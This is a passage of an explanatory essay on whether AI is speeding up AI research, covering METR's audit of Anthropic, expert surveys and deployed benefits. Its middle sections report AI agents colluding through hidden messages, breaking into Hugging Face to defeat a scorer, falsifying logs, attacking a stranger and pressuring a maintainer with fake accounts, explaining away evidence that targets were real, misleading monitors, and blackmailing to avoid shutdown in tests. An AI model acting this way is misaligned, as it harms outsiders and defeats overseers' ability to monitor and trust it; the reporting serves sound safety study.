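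Some of the largest gains are in research with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These speedups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. Comparisons between models are fairer because they all started from the same code.

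In another Anthropic experiment, agents with more freedom studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents, which devised their own hypotheses and shared findings, reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. These scores are not a general comparison of research ability, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

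Anthropic also tried to measure judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier.

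The sample favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher made a mistake. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the model would have had the better idea about 42 per cent of the time. At that rate, its advice would be useful as a second opinion, but a researcher who always followed it would do worse.

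*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions included much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks.

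These results fit Salvaggio's point about tasks that a computer can check, since no computer can quickly check whether a new research direction is good. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so failure there is more relevant than failure on an artificial puzzle. The standard was still demanding, because the judges were specialists in designing evaluations.

Anthropic has two replies to the objection that judgement is the part that matters. The first is that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. The second is that judgement may turn out to be an ability like any other, which models lack for a time and then acquire. The first reply supports a period of faster progress better than it supports an explosion, because if AI makes everything except choosing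 a direction nearly effortless, the people who choose will limit the pace. Anthropic has already seen a mild version of this, since its engineers have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it.

### METR's audit of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of whether Anthropic's models are improving faster and how much of the change is due to AI. This differs from benchmarks, which measure what a model can do alone, and surveys, which record what people think it does for them. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use.

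The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Overall, METR puts the figure at "around twice", but would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3.

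Including unreleased models changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace of progress, but that recent internal models fit a sustained acceleration better. People outside the companies may therefore learn of a change in pace only months after it happens.

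METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If so, and if progress has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times as fast as it was before the acceleration. METR thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The public cannot properly examine this judgement because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it.

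Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle the matter.

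### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubled progress would require researchers to be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the audit. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and more training computing. If computing grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
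2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and only the researchers speed up, their work has to go up by the square of the gain in algorithms, so by four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, keeping up the pace might take a gain of about ten.

Informal reports from Anthropic staff put the gain at about 12, which Cotra thinks fits surprisingly well. But this agreement supports the calculation only modestly, because developers in METR's trial judged their own speed so badly. The result is also very sensitive to the starting figure. If algorithms account for 70 per cent of progress, a doubling requires researchers to work about six times as fast at the second step. A gain of 1.4, METR's lower estimate, would require them to work only about two and a half times as fast.

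*My picture of the present in AI* works in the opposite direction and reaches a much lower figure. It estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of researchers' work, their work is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of progress. This estimate and Cotra's describe the same chain of causes, and they differ mainly because this one starts from a modest gain for engineers, while Cotra's starts from METR's later finding that progress had doubled.

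### Why Anthropic's threshold rested on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if it is plausible that automation is the cause rather than, say, more computing power.

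Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

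In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy accepts either observation or expectation. Because estimates were so close to two, the company could expect the next models to exceed the threshold without having to show that current ones already had.

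Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already crossed the line. The two positions are closer than they seem, because METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks while the policy refers to overall capabilities, and models are weakest at judgement, which METR's main index hardly tests. Anthropic's announcement is a forecast rather than another measurement, so it should not count as independent support for METR's figure.

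### Whether companies exaggerate

Anthropic and OpenAI both gain if investors believe their products are speeding up the development of better ones. Anthropic published its figures in the same year as a very large stock-market flotation, and chose which ones to publish. This commercial interest is a good reason to discount the most impressive numbers, especially those that depend on staff opinion or on a company's own AI as judge.

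Exaggeration does not explain all of the reported acceleration, however. In August, Anthropic's public figure was lower than METR thought the evidence warranted. OpenAI published its agents' 75 per cent failure rate on inference code, and Anthropic published the test in which its models usually did worse than researchers who had chosen well. Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it depended on Anthropic for access and data. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe that progress sped up, but less reason to trust any exact figure for the speedup.

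More voluntary disclosure would not solve this, because companies could still choose what to disclose. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports, which could go to officials and independent auditors instead of the public. The reports would cover AI's share of research contributions and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They would also show how spending divides between people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers. Economists need that breakdown to estimate the returns to research effort, r.

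### What would count as observing an explosion

AI is already helping to build better AI, and this appears to be speeding up progress at Anthropic. But at twice the old pace, a year's progress still takes six months, which is far too slow to count as an explosion.

The pace of progress would also have to keep rising as AI improved. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But the pace could also double once if AI had raised progress to a new steady rate, or if it had quickly automated the easy tasks and was about to reach the hard ones. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated measurements, and current ones are imprecise. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a real rise from 1.9 to 2.5 could be mistaken for noise.

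A better indicator would be the computing power needed to train a model of some fixed ability. Buying more chips does not change it, and it does not saturate as benchmarks do. Suppose this amount now falls to a third of its previous level each year. If it began falling that much every few months, and then every few weeks, while staff and computing for experiments grew at their usual rates, that would be strong evidence of a software-driven intelligence explosion. The evidence would be stronger still if models also improved at choosing research questions.

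The same measurements could count against an explosion. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for several years and efficiency still improved at its old rate, then either r would be too low for an explosion or something other than labour would be limiting progress.

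## What deployed systems show about benefit and control

Measuring the pace of AI research cannot settle whether faster research would be good or bad for people. What AI systems have already done is better evidence. In 2026 they helped to prove a famous conjecture, beat physicians at diagnosing simulated cases and designed proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. Some also broke into the computers of outside organisations while trying to pass tests. The successes support the optimists' claims about how useful AI can be, and the break-ins support the risk-focused view that developers control it unreliably. Both kinds of evidence are weaker guides to much stronger systems, though not equally.

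### Benefits that people can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

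People could accept the result without trusting Claude. If the checker is sound and people have confirmed that the theorem in the file is the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is valid even if its author was careless or hostile. The same would be true of a proof by a far stronger AI, so this kind of benefit should continue as AI becomes much more capable. But few problems come with such a check. For example, no program can confirm overnight that a drug is safe.

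In medicine, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study the company published in *Science*. Its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, which matter to more patients, the scores were 80 and 47 per cent. Nobody's treatment depended on the answers, so the study cannot show whether patients would live longer.

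*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports tests of the general-purpose GPT-6 models on work that usually requires specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, though specialised models had helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That rate is useful because a laboratory that tests 50 designs should find five or six that bind. But binding is only an early step towards a medicine, and each later step takes longer to test.

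Testing already seems to hold many scientists up. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The reported time saving may be unreliable, since people often misjudge how much time AI saves them and Google, which sells AI, was one of the organisations behind the survey. The growing backlog is harder to dismiss because it does little to promote AI. It would also make sense if good ideas were becoming easier to produce while laboratory time stayed scarce. The need for laboratory time was the weak point in Amodei's argument about biology.

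Even a successful drug takes years to test and approve. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had begun a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval, of a drug for lung scarring that it had found with AI (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...*). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Chan and colleagues warn that even AI that was generally more capable than people might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supplies of specialised materials and comply with regulations. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce new mathematics within weeks but still take years to produce new medicines.

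### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of cybersecurity tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this.

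METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours they had found a general way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to read the records of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a company to get around this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

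Several details support the risk-focused view. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and one agent coordinated the work of hundreds. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

The agents' aims were narrow, though. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators, reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They wanted a passing score, and there is no sign that they valued power for its own sake. This is reassuring about motive but less so about control, because a false record misleads everyone who relies on it, including people the agents did not mean to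 deceive.

The 1,200 were a small minority of all the agents, but many of the others may never have seen the messages. Of the agents that took part in the exchange, more than half joined the attack. The investigators' account of motives is less certain than their counts. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to hand much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of the activity to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The break-in is therefore weak evidence about the products customers use, but better evidence about an intelligence explosion, which would probably begin with unreleased models working in large numbers inside a company.

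### Models that explained the evidence away

Anthropic found four incidents of its own in which Claude models got into real outside systems. In each, the model's instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected. In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

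The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Researchers reran the model from points partway through the incident and made the evidence clearer. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same observations one at a time, without the task, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it was less likely to do so when that meant abandoning its task.

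The other cases were less clear-cut. An internal research model also reasoned its way to the false conclusion that the internet was a replica, then corrected itself and stopped, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed, without checking, that the attack was allowed. Anthropic has not examined the fourth incident in the same depth.

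The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5, out of 43 attempts. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

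Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and edited the model's notes to find out what would have stopped the attack. Even after 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually said the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm.

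A model's biased reasoning can also mislead the AI systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's AI monitors would have flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in Anthropic's incident. When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50 per cent. This is a serious problem for any plan in which AI systems supervise a rapid series of successors, though Anthropic's newer blocking monitors would have caught the behaviour in this case.

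### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need good conduct in training to carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to achieve this on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

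Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient training material was a set of conversations, quite different from the tests, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Training on these lowered the rate to about 1 per cent with a twenty-eighth of the data that test-like examples needed, and the model also did better on a broader assessment.

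Training directly on cases that resemble the test did not produce a comparable improvement on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the warning sign without fixing the problem.

Other results are less encouraging. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had learned from beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about good AI conduct survived later reinforcement learning. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers found little difference on more realistic tests between models trained on documents about well-behaved AI and models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. The two groups used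 different models and documents, so both results may be right, but the method is not yet dependable, because it worked in one laboratory and not in the other.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but it comes from researchers with unusually good access, whose employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. *Teaching Claude Why*, however, shows that good behaviour can carry over to other contexts.

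The UK AISI experiments suggest where alignment training may fail. Kutasov and colleagues made models act better by teaching them to give good advice, but Mythos 5 gave the right answer about harming a stranger and attacked anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues think alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, that is a problem for automated AI research, which consists largely of such tasks.

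Training models to accept failure when they meet a legitimate obstacle might still help. Anthropic had early versions of exercises that rewarded this, but left them out of the final Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Developers racing to build the next system would face the same temptation to favor usability, with less time to think.

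### From present systems to stronger ones

The incidents do not prove that stronger AI would cause a catastrophe. All of them happened during cybersecurity tests, with some of the usual safeguards off. In its four cases, Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, although most of those transcripts probably offered little opportunity for harm. Disaster would require a system that kept pursuing harmful aims when people tried to stop it and was strong enough to succeed, which these systems were not.

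Developers also learned from the failures, which is how Altman expects society to cope. Newer Claude models did better in simulations of the incidents, but the amount of improvement depends heavily on the test:

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulation | Attempted attack on an outsider in simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
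| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The columns count different actions in different scenarios, and Anthropic's automated tester was trying to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 has the worst results in both columns. Mythos 5.1 rarely misbehaves in one simulation but does harm in a third of runs in the other. In Anthropic's simulation, models did severe harm only after correctly stating that something around them was fake.

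A low score is also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of the UK AISI runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at noticing tests. A much stronger system would presumably notice more often still, so its good conduct under supervision would be weaker evidence when more is at stake, whereas a computer-checked proof would remain as convincing as before.

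Even a model that could not recognise a test might fail too rarely for testers to see a failure. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. Across a million similar tasks, that rate would produce about 10,000 failures.

Long use in the real world gives more data about a system's safety, but somebody has to look for the failures. In March 2026, METR (2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test that January, but Anthropic did not discover this until August, so nobody had searched part of the record that made the model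 look safe. METR's conclusion may well have been right anyway, since the incident was far from a catastrophe and did not involve the public version.

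## Surveys and interviews: what AI researchers expect

Tests of current AI systems reveal little about when much stronger ones will arrive, so many people ask experts. The most recent detailed forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent and thought that, if it does come, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave the same probability, but their midpoint was 2047 instead of 2050.

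Collectively, the experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40 per cent, under a demanding definition. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial AI system must outperform a worker who is better than nine in ten of their colleagues on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists also had to forecast whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, so someone who expected AGI in 2035 but thought the others would be slow to agree would give a later date.

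Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) note in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the panel's medians may be too cautious. The median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040, and AI did so in 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis.

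### How the dates have moved

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 (31 per cent) answered. Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was an even chance of it arriving around 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

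*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds of a longer survey series that began in 2016. The researchers invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which they defined more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did: unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could take over every occupation.

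| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to outperform people at every task moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys. Grace and colleagues also recruited from more conferences in 2023, but this does not explain the change, because respondents from the new and original venues had similar opinions.

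The last two columns are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, yet the dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents who had just thought about surgeons and truck drivers may have found full automation harder to imagine.

A smaller change in wording also affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 50 per cent chance of being reached, and the others gave the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 or 50 years. In 2023 the first method gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second gave the same chance within 34 years. That gap is wider than the shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift still looks real, because it was statistically significant among people who had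 answered the same form of the question. Changes between rounds are therefore better evidence than any single date.

LEAP's 2050 and the 2047 in the table come from different groups of people who answered different questions, so the later date is not evidence that experts have become more doubtful.

### Whether an explosion would follow

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly right. In their version, AI does nearly all research and development, which speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. Within five years, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent chose "even chance", which covered probabilities from 41 to 60 per cent.

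Respondents were more cautious about a very fast change. They gave a median chance of 20 per cent that the pace of global technology would rise dramatically within two years of machines being able to do every task, and 80 per cent that it would within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at every profession, the medians were 10 per cent within two years and 60 per cent within 30. These figures are compatible with the even chance for the argument, which allows five years and is only about what the feedback "could" do.

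These medians were the same in 2016, except that the 60 per cent was 50 per cent then. So researchers moved their forecast for human-level AI 14 years earlier but hardly changed their expectations of what would follow it. They seem to treat its timing and its consequences as separate questions, or at least to have seen nothing by 2023 that was relevant to the second.

The wording may also understate belief in an explosion confined to software. "Technological progress" includes medicine and manufacturing, which depend on slow physical work. A respondent could expect AI research to become a hundred times faster and still doubt that technological progress as a whole would speed up tenfold in five years.

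The panel's more recent forecasts suggest few experts expect explosive change this decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports answers to questions from late 2025 about signs of AI improving itself. The median expert expected the leading AI companies' value per employee to rise by about 40 per cent by the end of 2030, and newcomers' share of hiring at large technology companies to stay at about 7 per cent. Someone who thought AI was about to replace AI researchers would probably have expected larger changes.

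Expectations for 2040 are higher. In the spring of 2026, experts gave on average a 24 per cent chance that AI would by then have had an impact comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11 per cent chance that its impact would be comparable to that of the rise of humans. An intelligence explosion before 2040 would probably have an impact on one of these two scales, though AI could also have such an impact without one.

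### Twenty-five interviews about automated research

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, of 182 invited, and collected the reasons for their views, which surveys with fixed answers do not record. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

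Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would worsen every other AI risk by speeding everything up. In 17, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. In six, they raised the danger that whoever automated research first would gain a lasting hold on power.

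Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Many more doubted that growth would be explosive, and participants gave technical reasons for doubt in 16 interviews. Limited computing power came up in 11 and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder to automate.

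A PhD student made this last argument most fully. The student argued that nobody can tell in advance which idea will transform a field, so it is difficult to judge whether a model has had one. The student also argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, whereas models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Two participants thought AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad. In METR's later tests, models designed AI evaluations that METR's staff found useless, which is consistent with these doubts.

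A researcher at one of the companies objected instead to the "all or nothing" picture in which somebody one day gets self-improvement to work. This participant expected a gradual change that people could observe, which leaves open how far the process would go.

Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often thought that automating research would take new concepts. All the company participants said that their colleagues regularly discussed AI self-improvement and that their employers encouraged this, while academics had often given it little thought. One PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

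Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at coding and research for themselves. In the main text, they report that of the 20 participants who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the others thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The lower figure is safer to use. Those who expected secrecy pointed out that a public release would help competitors and use up computing power the company needed for its own research. Those who expected release thought companies would need the revenue.

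The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Ten participants came through personal recommendations and contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers, and seven had written papers on subjects such as self-improvement. Field and colleagues sought out critics too, but people who think the subject is a waste of time are unlikely to spend an hour discussing it. One author also devised all the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts.

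The timing of the interviews also matters, because they ended just before the period in which METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. A professor in China had said that 10,000 lines of entirely correct code would be a milestone. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, although a proof in Lean is much easier to check than ordinary software.

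### Whether the result would be good or bad

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

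Researchers' estimates of extinction risk depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high answers. Another group, asked only about cases caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Respondents were evidently expressing a rough level of concern, so the difference between 5 and 10 per cent means little.

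Answers to an open question give a very different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers surveyed in summer 2024. Asked what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risks and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 11 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Overall, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

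O'Donovan and colleagues regard the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. The figure shows that extinction is not most researchers' main concern, but not how probable they think it is. A researcher who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 95 per cent chance of widespread misinformation might reasonably name misinformation, so the figure is consistent with Grace and colleagues' result.

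LEAP's experts expect faster AI progress to increase the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert puts the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow, and at 10 per cent if AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The same panel also expects rapid progress to bring large benefits. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, also from the Institute, reports forecasts of a ten-year increase in life expectancy and over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases.

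### Why one answer does not imply the others

Grace and colleagues gave many of the questions to different random groups, and the answers within each group varied widely. There may therefore be no single researcher who holds all three median views: human-level AI in 2047, an even chance of an explosion and a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

A researcher can, without contradiction, expect advanced AI soon, doubt that there will be an explosion, and be seriously concerned about harm. For example, one might expect machines to do every task by 2035, put the chance of an explosion at 10 per cent because experiments need scarce computing power, and put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent because terrorists could use ordinary human-level AI to make a plague.

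The data contain hints of such combinations. In all three rounds of the series, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. But Field and colleagues' participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The doubtful PhD student in their interviews also expected AI to find much more efficient ways of training models within a year or two. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

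### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

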